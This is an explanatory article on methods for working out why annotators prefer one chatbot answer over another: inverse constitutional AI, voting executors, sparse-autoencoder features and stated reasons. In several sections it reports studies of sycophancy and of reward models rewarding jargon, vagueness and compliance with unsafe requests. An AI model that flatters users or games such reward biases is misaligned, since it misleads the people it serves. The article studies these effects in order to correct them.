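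A judge that matches 34 percent of the flipped labels would match about 66 percent if it simply reversed each verdict, which is a higher score than the constitution achieves. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the model may be doing something similar. A few principles such as "Select the response that contains incorrect or nonsensical logic" may lead it to adopt an "opposite persona" and choose the worse answer even on pairs that no principle covers. Leaving duplicate principles in the list raised the score on the smaller flipped test from 66 to 70 percent. This fits the explanation, since repetition might strengthen the persona without adding information about the labels.

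The flipped test therefore shows that a few sentences written from a small set of labels can override a model's usual preferences, but it is much weaker evidence that those sentences name the right reasons. The cats-and-lemon dataset is better evidence for that, because reversing the verdicts gave only 62 percent, compared with 87 percent using the constitution.

The model applying the constitution also had to be capable enough. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 39 percent using constitutions that GPT-4o had written for the smaller flipped test. With the best of these constitutions, GPT-4o scored 70 percent and two Claude models from Anthropic each scored about 59 percent.

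### Explaining one person or one group

Findeis and colleagues also generated constitutions of three principles each for two individual Arena visitors, one with 12 labels and one with nine. Averaged over six runs, the constitutions raised GPT-4o's agreement with the first visitor from 83 to 93 percent and with the second from 89 to 94 percent. Those gains amount to about one more label out of 12 and half a label out of nine, and the researchers scored each constitution on the same labels they used to generate it. With so little data, the principles may describe the topics of a few conversations better than the person. For example, one constitution for the first visitor included a principle about providing context for the word "plagiarism".

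Findeis and colleagues studied group preferences using PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,396 annotators from many countries. Earlier research had found that annotators born in one region ranked Mistral-7b unusually high. From 30 pairs in which these annotators had preferred Mistral's answer, ICAI produced constitutions that mostly favoured concise answers. Using these constitutions reproduced 77 percent of the labels, compared with 58 percent without a constitution.

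The preferred answer in all 30 pairs came from Mistral, so any principle describing Mistral's style would fit the labels, whether or not these annotators cared about that style. They may have preferred Mistral's answers for their brevity, but testing this would require pairs in which Mistral's answer was the longer one, or pairs of other models' answers that differed in length. Findeis and colleagues warn that several explanations can fit a demographic group's labels, and that someone could pick the one that suits a prejudice.

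### Grouping the differences first

ICAI writes each principle from a single pair of responses, and later steps can only select among these principles. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, regard this as ICAI's main weakness. When they ran ICAI, one principle it produced was to select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce.

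Their simpler fix asks the model for more general principles and takes the one nearest the centre of each cluster instead of a random one. Their more ambitious version groups the pairs before writing anything:

1. Three embedding models represent every answer by its content, its style and its sentiment.
2. For each pair and each model, the program subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. The result represents how the two answers differ.
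3. It clusters these differences and keeps the tightest, best-separated clusters across all three models.
4. From each of these clusters it takes three representative pairs and asks a language model for principles that explain them together.

If annotators preferred the more polite answer in many conversations about different subjects, the style differences in those pairs should be similar. A language model that sees three of these pairs at once should be less likely to write a principle about the subject of one conversation, such as hot sauce.

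Henneking and Beger compared both versions with ICAI on three sets of labels. For the first, GPT-4o rewrote rejected answers to follow five known principles. The second came from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI ratings, and contained only pairs whose ratings clearly differed. The third came from Anthropic's harmlessness data. As a control, they gave the judge an unrelated constitution that included a preference for cats over dogs.

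| Test labels | Unrelated constitution | ICAI | Simpler fix | Difference clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known principles (50 pairs) | 62.5% | 92% | 94% | 93% |
| UltraFeedback (500 pairs) | 46.95% | 71.2% | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| Harmlessness (500 pairs) | 56.6% | 60.65% | 60.55% | 60.75% |

Clustering the differences helped by five points on UltraFeedback and hardly at all elsewhere. The comparison with an unrelated constitution may be more informative, because on the harmlessness labels, principles extracted from 1,000 training pairs did only four points better than principles about something else.

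Henneking and Beger also tried to measure whether the recovered principles resembled the known ones, which reconstruction accuracy doesn't show. An AI judge rated the similarity of the two lists from 1 to 10. ICAI's principles scored 5.0 and those from the difference clusters scored 5.4. But the judge gave only 5.8 when comparing the known list with itself, so these ratings are a rough guide at best.

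Other variants change where the principles come from. *AutoRule* (2025) asks a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, to justify each label. The model then extracts rules from the justifications and merges duplicates, and the rules become part of the training reward. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) also generates criteria from single pairs, but then selects a small set with as little overlap as possible. Some researchers have models debate a pair before writing principles, and others start from reasons that people wrote.

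### From a list of principles to a verdict

All these methods produce a list of principles. Clifford and colleagues, among them Findeis, argue that a list falls short of a rule because it doesn't determine what to do when two principles conflict or none applies. In their 2026 critique, they separate three jobs that ICAI combines. A discoverer writes the principles. An annotator, which is a language model, applies each principle to each pair and votes for one answer or marks the principle as not applicable. An executor turns the constitution, or the votes, into a single verdict.

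A principle's coverage is the share of pairs to which it applies, and its accuracy is the share of those pairs on which its vote matches the label. Both measures are useful, but they are a poor guide to how principles work together. Thirty copies of one good principle would each have high coverage and accuracy, but together they would reconstruct no more labels than one copy.

How much the executor matters is clear from the question about raw chicken. Answer C was short and right ("One or two days"), and answer D was long, full of safety advice and dangerously wrong. Suppose a constitution contains three principles, and their accuracy on past labels is as follows:

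| Principle | Accuracy | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Select the more correct answer | 80% | C |
| Select the more detailed answer | 60% | D |
| Select the answer with more safety advice | 60% | D |

The same constitution gives different answers under two voting rules. A majority vote gives D, by two to one. A priority vote follows the first principle that applies in a fixed order, and it gives C when the most accurate principle is first.

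Neither rule is always better. If the principles make their mistakes independently and the two answers start out equally likely to win, each vote multiplies the odds for its answer by the principle's accuracy divided by its error rate. The odds in favour of C are then (0.8/0.2) ÷ (0.6/0.4)², or about 1.8 to 1, so priority voting picks the likelier answer. With four weak principles on the other side, the odds would favour D by about 1.3 to 1. But detailed answers often contain more safety advice, so the two weak principles probably share many of their mistakes, and counting them as separate votes gives them too much weight.

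Clifford and colleagues compared executors in 18 configurations, using six language models on each of three datasets: AlpacaEval, Arena and PRISM. Each constitution had 30 principles. One executor was an AI judge that read the whole constitution and decided which answer was better overall. The others used only the separate votes: majority voting, priority voting, a small decision tree, and LightGBM, which adds up the output of many trees.

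They also tested a refined method, ICAI+. It tries each new principle on a sample of pairs and discards it if its coverage or accuracy is too low. If the accuracy is moderate, ICAI+ gives a language model the pairs on which the principle succeeded and failed, and asks for a more precise version. The revised principles often contain exceptions. For example, one selects the answer with the most correct and complete essential information, "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy".

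| Executor | Accuracy, ICAI | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agrees with AI judge, ICAI | Agrees with AI judge, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Small decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

The table shows averages on held-out pairs, and most of the accuracies have margins of error of two or three points. With ICAI principles, the AI judge and the majority vote differ in accuracy by less than four points, but they are quite different rules, giving different verdicts on more than a quarter of the pairs. Each pair has only two possible labels, so exactly one of them was right whenever they disagreed. Based on the table's averages, the judge alone was right on about 15 percent of all pairs and the majority vote alone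 on about 11 percent.

The clearest effect of refinement was broader coverage. Averaged over the 18 configurations, a principle in an ICAI constitution applied to 14 percent of the training pairs, while one in an ICAI+ constitution applied to 51 percent. ICAI+ had lower average accuracy than ICAI on training pairs (66 percent against 71 percent) but higher average accuracy on held-out pairs (62 percent against 60 percent). The ranking reversed partly because a principle that covers only a few training pairs can fit them by luck.

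### Why a small tree cannot count votes

Clifford and colleagues found that a decision tree did worst of the five executors, and they offer a mathematical explanation. The tree checks one principle's vote, takes a branch depending on the result, and repeats this with other principles until it reaches a leaf, which contains the verdict. It looks attractive because a person can follow it.

Suppose there are d principles, where d is odd, and each votes for A or B. A decision tree that follows the majority can return A only after it has checked at least (d + 1)/2 votes for A, since otherwise the remaining votes could still make B the winner. At most (d − 1)/2 votes are then unchecked, so each leaf for A covers at most 2^((d−1)/2) combinations of votes. A wins in half of all combinations, or 2^(d−1), so the tree needs at least 2^(d−1) / 2^((d−1)/2) = 2^((d−1)/2) leaves for A alone.

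That means at least two leaves with three principles, which is manageable, but at least 16,384 with 29 principles, far more than the 520 or 800 pairs in the training sets. Priority voting needs only 2d + 1 leaves for d principles, even when principles can be inapplicable, because most branches end immediately. For 29 principles, that is 59 leaves.

A tree small enough to read therefore tends towards a priority rule, whether or not the annotators used one. The small trees and the priority vote agreed on 84 percent of pairs when using ICAI principles and 96 percent when using ICAI+. A researcher who looked only at the tree might conclude that annotators check correctness first and ignore everything else, when the tree was too small to represent a balance of many considerations.

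### Two models, one principle

The votes also depend on which model applies the principle. One candidate principle that Findeis and colleagues tested was to select the response that "is more concise and structured". If one answer is more concise and the other is better structured, the vote depends on which quality the annotator model gives more weight. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes the general problem that terms such as "objectivity" mean different things in different traditions, but a model that applies them must settle on one meaning.

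Clifford and colleagues measured how often this changes a vote. They took ten principles from each of the six models and had all six apply them to the same pairs. With ICAI principles, two models agreed 82.8 percent of the time on whether a principle applied. When both found that it applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A single model, run again on the same principles and pairs, favoured the same answer as before 80.5 percent of the time. So inconsistency within each model explains some of the disagreement between models, but not all of it.

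Agreement varied widely across pairs of models. GPT-5.4 nano, the weakest of the six, agreed with each of the others on only 65 to 67 percent of votes. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o agreed with each other on 80 percent, about as often as a typical model agreed with itself. The problem may therefore be much smaller with more capable models, though the margins of error for individual pairs are wide.

Refinement hardly helped here. Agreement on direction rose to 73.0 percent, a change within the margin of error, while agreement on whether a principle applied fell to 80.9 percent. An exception such as "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy" makes a principle's wording more precise, but it also gives the annotator model another judgement to make.

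*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds a similar pattern when AI judges apply written safety criteria. Individual judges are reasonably consistent with themselves but disagree substantially with one another, especially about cultural sensitivity. The paper also notes that raw agreement can be misleading. If nearly every answer is safe, two judges who almost always choose "safe" will agree most of the time, even if they never flag the same answer as unsafe.

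### What the executor adds

An AI judge with a constitution still has its own preferences. In their AlpacaEval experiments, Findeis and colleagues prompted the judge to follow the principles where they applied and to choose at random otherwise. Yet they acknowledge that the prompt relies on the model's learned knowledge of human preferences to fill gaps. A judge can also ignore a silly principle or give more weight to a sensible one.

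This helps explain the gap between the AI judge and the majority vote. On PRISM, with GPT-5.4 nano used for every step, the AI judge reproduced 69 percent of the held-out labels, while a majority vote of the same ICAI principles reproduced 59 percent. Some of the ten-point gap may come from combining the principles better than a vote does, and some probably comes from preferences that aren't in the constitution.

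The results on training and held-out pairs also suggest that much of the AI judge's accuracy came from preferences the model had before it read the constitution. Averaged over all configurations, the majority vote's accuracy with ICAI principles fell from 69.5 percent on training pairs to 60.7 percent on held-out ones. A fall was likely because the researchers had chosen the 30 principles to maximise the majority vote's training score. The AI judge's accuracy fell only from 66.4 to 64.5 percent.

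Researchers can estimate the executor's share by running the same judge with no constitution, or with an unrelated one, as Henneking and Beger did. They can also use a majority vote, which adds no preference about the pair, although the annotator model's readings still affect the votes. With ICAI+ principles, the majority vote is more transparent and lowers accuracy by less than one point on average.

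None of these checks would narrow the candidates to a single constitution. Clifford and colleagues picked two ICAI runs on PRISM whose AI judges had almost the same held-out accuracy, 65.7 percent with DeepSeek v3.1 and 66.0 percent with GPT-4o mini. DeepSeek's principles favoured answers that showed understanding of the user's concern and paid attention to relationships. GPT-4o mini's favoured answers that invited the user to say more, gave practical cash-flow advice and avoided mentioning previous recipe failures. A reader would form a quite different picture of PRISM's annotators depending on which list they saw.

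Even two runs with the same models can produce conflicting principles. Findeis and colleagues generated six constitutions, each from a different random sample of AlpacaEval's original labels. Three had principles favouring verbose or redundant answers, while one of the six had a principle favouring concise ones.

Findeis and colleagues think a principle such as "select the response that includes redundant information" is worth investigating, even though they doubt that any annotator deliberately chose redundant answers. If the principle fits the labels, a reward model trained on them could learn to reward redundancy. They suggest removing or rebalancing the pairs that support an unwanted principle, or collecting more pairs that go against it. They think ICAI is very unlikely to find every harmful bias, so a constitution without unwanted principles doesn't show that the labels are unbiased.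 Social and cultural biases, including those about gender or minorities, can be harder to detect because they are often subtle and affect fewer pairs. The constitutions in these experiments showed no direct evidence of such biases, but Findeis and colleagues leave a thorough search to future research.

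## Which features of the answers predict the labels?

A constitution explains labels in sentences that a language model has to interpret to predict the labels. A more statistical approach measures features of the two answers, such as politeness or the use of lists, and estimates how much an answer's chance of being preferred varies with each one. The results differ greatly between datasets. They are also correlations, so a feature that predicts the labels may only occur alongside the actual reason for them.

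### Features named in advance

In the older version of this approach, an analyst lists the features first. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used it to study sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Claude 2, an Anthropic model, suggested features, and the researchers merged similar ones into a list of about two dozen. GPT-4 then compared the answers in every pair on each feature, such as which was more truthful or funnier, or rated them about the same.

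The researchers used these comparisons in a logistic regression, which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₙφₙ)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is a weight the regression estimates from the labels. If A is more truthful and the answers are equal on every other feature, the chance that the label favors A is σ(α), where α is the weight for truthfulness. A weight of 0.24 would make that chance 56 percent, about as large as any single effect in the study.

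Together, these small effects predicted 71.3 percent of held-out labels, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was among the strongest predictors of an answer being chosen, and truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

Sharma and colleagues repeated the regression on six subsets of the data, and then with one feature removed at a time to see how missing a feature might affect the results. Matching the user's beliefs was always among the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone sometimes ranked first. The second check could only remove features they had measured, and an unmeasured feature might behave quite differently.

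The list had no entry for refusing a request or asking a clarifying question, so the regression couldn't measure their effects, although both later turned out to matter in HH-RLHF. Some of the listed features, such as "better written" and "more relevant", were also close to overall judgments of quality. GPT-4's ratings of these features may partly reflect which answer it rates higher overall, so they could predict the labels well without explaining much.

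The definition of a feature matters too. "Matches the user's beliefs" covers both flattering someone who is wrong and agreeing with someone who is right. To separate the two, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model rate how strongly each answer agreed with the user, on a seven-step scale, and judge whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the percentage in which it agreed less. Community Alignment is a dataset with annotators from five countries.

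| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF, the dataset Sharma and colleagues used, may therefore be a preference for agreeing with people who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Arena voters favoured agreement even more when the user's moral claim was invalid. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Sharma and colleagues included truthfulness in their regression, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't hold other features constant.

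Sharma and colleagues also tested sycophancy more directly. They wrote prompts in which a user states a misconception, and asked crowdworkers to choose between a persuasive answer that agreed and a truthful one that explained the mistake. The crowdworkers usually chose the truthful answer, but less often when the misconception was harder to spot. Those who chose the sycophantic answer probably found it convincing, since they weren't the user being flattered.

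### Letting an algorithm find the features

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method, WIMHF for short, that doesn't need a list of features. It has four steps:

1. A program subtracts answer B's embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers, from answer A's, as Henneking and Beger did.
2. A sparse autoencoder summarises this difference using 32 features, of which only about four are active in a typical pair.
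3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and uses the description to decide which answer has more of the feature. The program keeps the feature only if these decisions correlate with its actual values.
4. A logistic regression estimates how each remaining feature relates to the labels.

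A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network with two parts. The encoder turns the 1,536 numbers into 32 feature values and sets all but the largest few to zero. The decoder rebuilds the 1,536 numbers from those few. Training adjusts both parts to make the rebuilt version as accurate as possible. Since about four values have to represent the whole difference, the network is most accurate when each feature stands for something that recurs across many pairs, such as one answer using bullet points and the other not. A feature's value is positive if answer A has more of it and negative if B does.

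The descriptions are approximate. The correlation in step 3 averaged 0.33, where 1 would be perfect, and with 300 pairs a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. Between 16 and 31 of the 32 features passed, depending on the dataset. Movva and colleagues recommend treating a description as a starting point and reading some of the pairs behind it.

The regression in step 4 takes one feature at a time:

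P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the value of the feature and ℓ is the difference in word count between the answers. The regression estimates the constant α and the weights β and γ. Movva and colleagues then convert β into a change in win rate, the average change in an answer's predicted chance of winning when it has the feature and the other answer doesn't.

Including ℓ prevents a feature such as "uses numbered lists" from seeming to predict the labels merely because answers with lists tend to be longer. The formula doesn't correct for other features, so when two often occur together, the estimated effect of each can include some of the other's.

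### What a dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable from expressed preferences. A measurable preference is a feature on which the two answers in a pair differ, so researchers could use the labels to learn whether annotators care about it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts the labels. If both answers in every pair were equally polite, politeness would not be a measurable preference, and researchers could not learn whether annotators valued it, no matter how many labels they collected.

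PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the features that predict the labels depend on where the answers come from. Annotators for both datasets were instructed to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers come from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers to each prompt and was instructed to make them reflect diverse values. Those answers have a fairly consistent style but differ in content, such as whether they recommend budget or luxury options.

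Finding the measurable preferences doesn't require labels, so a developer can run the first three steps before paying annotators. If the developer notices that the answers never differ in some important respect, they can generate new answers that do.

### What annotators preferred

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems. These are some of the larger effects:

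| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
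| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Arena's voters and HH-RLHF's annotators appear to want opposite things when a request is toxic. Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found models correctly declining toxic requests and voters choosing the answer that complied. Arena's visitors write their own prompts, so someone who asks for a sexual story presumably wants one. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the less harmful answer counts as the preferred one.

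To compare datasets more directly, the researchers used a language model to check 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets for the same features. Flippant jokes raised an answer's win rate in Arena and Reddit but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets, so they may be training reward models on preferences that cancel each other out.

One of the seven datasets, the Tülu 3 mixture, doesn't contain human feedback, despite the paper's title. Its labels come from AI judges of roughly GPT-4's ability, according to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026). The features that predict those labels therefore describe the preferences of language models.

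Annotators within a dataset can also disagree. Community Alignment records who gave each label, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate weight for each annotator and measure how much the weights varied. The preference for lists over prose varied most. Prose was very unpopular overall, but they estimate that 18 percent of annotators preferred it.

### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues measured predictions by AUC, the chance that a method rates answer A as more likely to win in a randomly chosen pair that A won than in one that A lost. Guessing scores 0.5. Across five datasets, the sparse features averaged 0.672 and a reward model that read the full text averaged 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

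The results varied widely across datasets. On Arena, the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so a few simple features predicted the labels nearly as well as the reward model did. On HH-RLHF, the features scored 0.587 and the reward model 0.789.

The older regression did about as well as a reward model on part of HH-RLHF. Its result isn't directly comparable with WIMHF's, but the difference between the methods suggests what WIMHF's sparse features miss. For the older regression, GPT-4 read the prompt as well as the answers, so it could judge whether an answer was relevant or true. WIMHF uses embeddings of the answers alone, which Movva and colleagues think are unlikely to capture correctness. When they let the effect of an answer's embedding depend on the prompt, AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

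This is a serious limitation for anyone looking for reasons. For the egg question, WIMHF might find that answer A was longer and contained safety advice, but it would probably miss that A was correct. (The researchers' filter might also have removed the question, since it has a right answer.)

WIMHF still found more features that predict the labels than ICAI. Movva and colleagues took each method's top ten features on each of five datasets and tested whether each feature predicted the labels after accounting for length and the other nine features. For WIMHF, 43 of 50 did, compared with 28 of 50 for ICAI. ICAI did not find the Arena voters' preference for unsafe answers and for formatting. Its principles tended to be broader, such as answering the question directly and with specifics.

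### Are these the annotators' reasons?

Some Community Alignment annotators explained in writing why they chose an answer, and WIMHF never used these explanations. For 5,000 of them, Movva and colleagues asked a language model whether the explanation matched any of the four features active for that pair of answers. At least one feature matched for 60.4 percent of the explanations, compared with 33.3 percent when they used four random inactive features.

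This shows that the method finds differences that people notice, but it's weaker evidence that those differences decided the choice. The two answers hardly differ on an inactive feature, so annotators had little reason to mention it. The language model had instructions to ignore direction, so the feature "does not discuss AI" counted as a match even if the annotator had liked the discussion of AI. Annotators may also be wrong about their own reasons.

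Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure the features cause people's preferences. The figure for sustainability, for example, probably reflects Community Alignment's annotators rejecting answers that were off the point. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the planet. Another wanted help building a website and got advice about the environmental impact of web hosting. A dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75 percent of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

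The instruction to write answers with diverse values may have caused the problem by producing answers that mentioned sustainability even when it was irrelevant. If users had asked about solar panels, the same annotators might well have preferred the answers that mentioned sustainability.

### Flipping a thousand labels

Whatever the annotators' reason was, a reward model trained on Community Alignment could learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, including in answers about solar panels.

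Movva and colleagues showed how much a single feature can matter by changing some of Arena's labels. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where one answer most clearly refused a request and the other complied. They then trained a small reward model on the altered data and tested it on RewardBench 2, which measures how often a reward model gives the best answer to a prompt the highest score.

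A reward model trained on the original labels chose correctly on 8.9 percent of the safety prompts, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. After the swap, it chose correctly on 46.2 percent. Its scores for other abilities, including maths and following instructions, changed by less than the margin of error.

Changing the labels on these pairs changed the reward model's behaviour, which is good evidence that the original labels had taught it to favour unsafe answers. The experiment doesn't show why the voters chose those answers. The altered labels no longer record anyone's preference, so a developer who uses them is overruling the voters, which is reasonable for safety but harder to defend for matters of taste.

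The same swap affects rankings. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the Arena scores of 30 models with the altered labels, 16 scores changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Looking inside the reward model

Other researchers look for features inside the reward model. As a language model processes an answer, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder can break these down into features, as it does with embeddings. This takes far more features, often tens of thousands, because activations represent everything the model has extracted from the text, not only how two answers differ.

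*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies this to a reward model called SARM. The researchers ran SARM on a separate preference dataset, collected the passages that activated each feature, and asked GPT-4o to describe what the passages had in common. They classified each feature as positive or negative, depending on whether it was more active in answers that people preferred. One positive feature responds to structured, analytical content such as calculations and code, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy.

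*SparseRM* (2025) describes a smaller version, which selects the features that best separate preferred from rejected answers and calculates a score from those alone. One test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The researchers judged four of the ten most prominent features to be directly about whether a statement is correct. One of the ten is described as "WRONG, untrue remarks". They conclude that the model has developed internal mechanisms for judging correctness.

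Another feature on the list is "Negation or disagreement". True answers in TruthfulQA often deny a popular myth, so a model could identify many of them from the denial alone, without checking whether it is justified.

The advantage of these methods is that the features help to produce the score. A researcher can therefore test whether a feature is an operative reason for the score by switching it off and seeing whether the score changes. But this test only shows what the reward model's score depends on, and the annotators may have chosen their labels for other reasons.

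### Where reward models and people differ

The reward models that favoured "Love" or "Freedom" are one sign of such a gap. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the starting models' word probabilities.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared reward models with people directly. They created counterfactual pairs of answers for five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For a question about the benefits of exercise, a plain answer might mention healthy blood pressure, while the jargon version refers to "hemodynamic homeostasis". A language model rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any general effect of rewriting would affect both.

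For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and four reward models trained on the same data scored the same pairs. The reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4 percent of the time. They disagreed least about lists, at around 15 percent, because people liked lists too. They disagreed more than half the time about jargon and vagueness.

The overall figure probably exaggerates the difference. In a sample of the reward models' training data, answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4 percent of the time. A reward model that learned exactly that preference would score the jargon version slightly higher in every pair where nothing else differed. But if each person chose that version 54.4 percent of the time, a majority of three would choose it in only about 57 percent of pairs. The reward model would then disagree with the majority on about 43 percent of pairs, despite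 having learned people's preference perfectly.

Disagreement above 50 percent can't arise in this way, so the results for jargon and vagueness are more convincing. The correlations point in the same direction. Across the five features, having more of a feature went with a higher score from a reward model (a correlation of +0.36) but with slightly less approval from people (−0.12). Perhaps annotators had originally chosen answers with jargon because experts tend to write both jargon and good answers. Once Bharadwaj and colleagues added jargon without adding any substance, people no longer preferred it, but the reward models still did. (The people who judged the new pairs were presumably not the annotators behind the training labels, so some of the difference may come from that.)

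Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs of answers in which the one with the exaggerated feature lost. This reduced the models' disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent without harming performance on a general benchmark.

These fixes require someone to identify the feature first, and they can have side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several such features at once, so suppressing one may shift the reward to another. It names sycophancy and expressed confidence as the most likely substitutes for length. It also cites a 2025 experiment with two methods of making reward models less sensitive to length. Both methods lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

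## What is gained by asking annotators for their reasons?

A researcher can ask annotators for their reasons instead of inferring them from labels. In the accuracy-and-length example, the more accurate answer was always longer, so the labels determined only the sum of the two weights. If every annotator writes that they chose the answer for its accuracy, and they are right, the researcher knows that length had no weight without having to collect new pairs.

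But the annotators might have chosen by length and written about accuracy because it sounds like a better reason. The researcher would then draw the wrong conclusion about why they chose as they did. A reward model trained on those explanations might still turn out well, because it could learn to reward accuracy and so prefer the short, correct answer about raw chicken to the long, dangerous one.

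Annotators' stated reasons can be useful as training data, as evidence of the actual reasons behind their labels, or as both. If adding stated reasons makes a reward model more accurate, they are good training data, but they still may not be the reasons that led annotators to choose their labels.

### Four ways to ask

Researchers collect reasons in four main forms. The table shows what an annotator who preferred answer A in the egg example might provide.

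| Form | Example | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | "A gives the right time and B is dangerous" | Minutes of writing, then sorting | Reasons the annotator doesn't notice or won't admit |
| Ticks on a fixed list | "Correct" and "safe" | Seconds, once someone has written the list | Reasons that aren't on the list |
| Marked passages | "Up to one week" in A, "three weeks" in B | A second reading of both answers | Length, tone and anything an answer left out |
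| Ratings by attribute | Correctness: 5 for A, 1 for B | One rating per attribute per answer | Which attribute decided the choice |

Reasons ticked on a list are easy to count, but the list can suggest reasons that annotators hadn't considered. An annotator who never thought about safety may tick "safe" after seeing it there. Highlighted passages show which words mattered to the annotator, but not why. Someone who highlights "three weeks" may think it is wrong or too blunt.

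If an annotator rates A higher than B for both correctness and detail, the researcher still has to work out which mattered. When correct answers also tend to be more detailed, the two qualities are as hard to separate in the ratings as in the answers themselves. An annotator who has already decided that A is better may also rate it higher on everything.

### Seven thousand pairs with written reasons

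In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected ratings along with free-text reasons. They believed theirs was the first openly released, general-purpose preference dataset to include reasons written by people.

The contractor Scale AI gave each pair of answers to three to five annotators. They first rated both answers on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, though they could reject both answers as invalid. Finally, they explained their preference in a text box.

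The explanations averaged about 100 words. At 40 words a minute, that is two and a half minutes of typing per label, or roughly 1,000 hours for the 24,698 explanations that remained after cleaning.

To clean the labels, the researchers averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair. They dropped the 10 percent of pairs on which even those three differed widely and the 22 percent on which the average rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators, measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Much of that rise was inevitable because the researchers had removed the disagreements.

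They also discarded the 7.6 percent of explanations that never stated which answer was better. Some of these listed strengths and weaknesses without comparing the answers, and others said the two were equally good. The form had forced annotators in the second group to choose, so only their explanations gave evidence that their labels recorded no real preference.

To find out what annotators wrote about, Wang and colleagues had a language model check one explanation per pair for a list of topics:

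| Topic | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 61.4% |
| Coherence | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 8.0% |
| Style, such as friendliness or humour | 5.9% |
| Matching the user's views or writing style | 1.4% |

The last two rows cover features that Sharma and colleagues used in their study of sycophancy, where matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of a label. Wang and colleagues take the low figures as a sign that their instructions kept annotators focused on substance.

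That may be right, but annotators could also tell from the instructions what a good reason looked like. The instructions ranked the considerations: following the user's instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. An annotator who liked an answer for its friendliness would have known to give a different reason. A regression on the labels, like the one Sharma and colleagues ran, could help distinguish these possibilities. If friendliness predicted the choices of annotators who hardly ever mentioned it, their stated reasons would be incomplete.

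### Did the reasons improve the reward model?

Wang and colleagues tested the reasons as training data for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that compares two answers. In the full version, the model learned to write an annotator's explanation and then a sentence giving the verdict. In the simplest version, it learned to output only the number of the better answer. They evaluated each version on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which the better one is known.

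| What the model learned to write | Overall | Close calls in ordinary chat | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, then verdict | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Verdict sentence | 88.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
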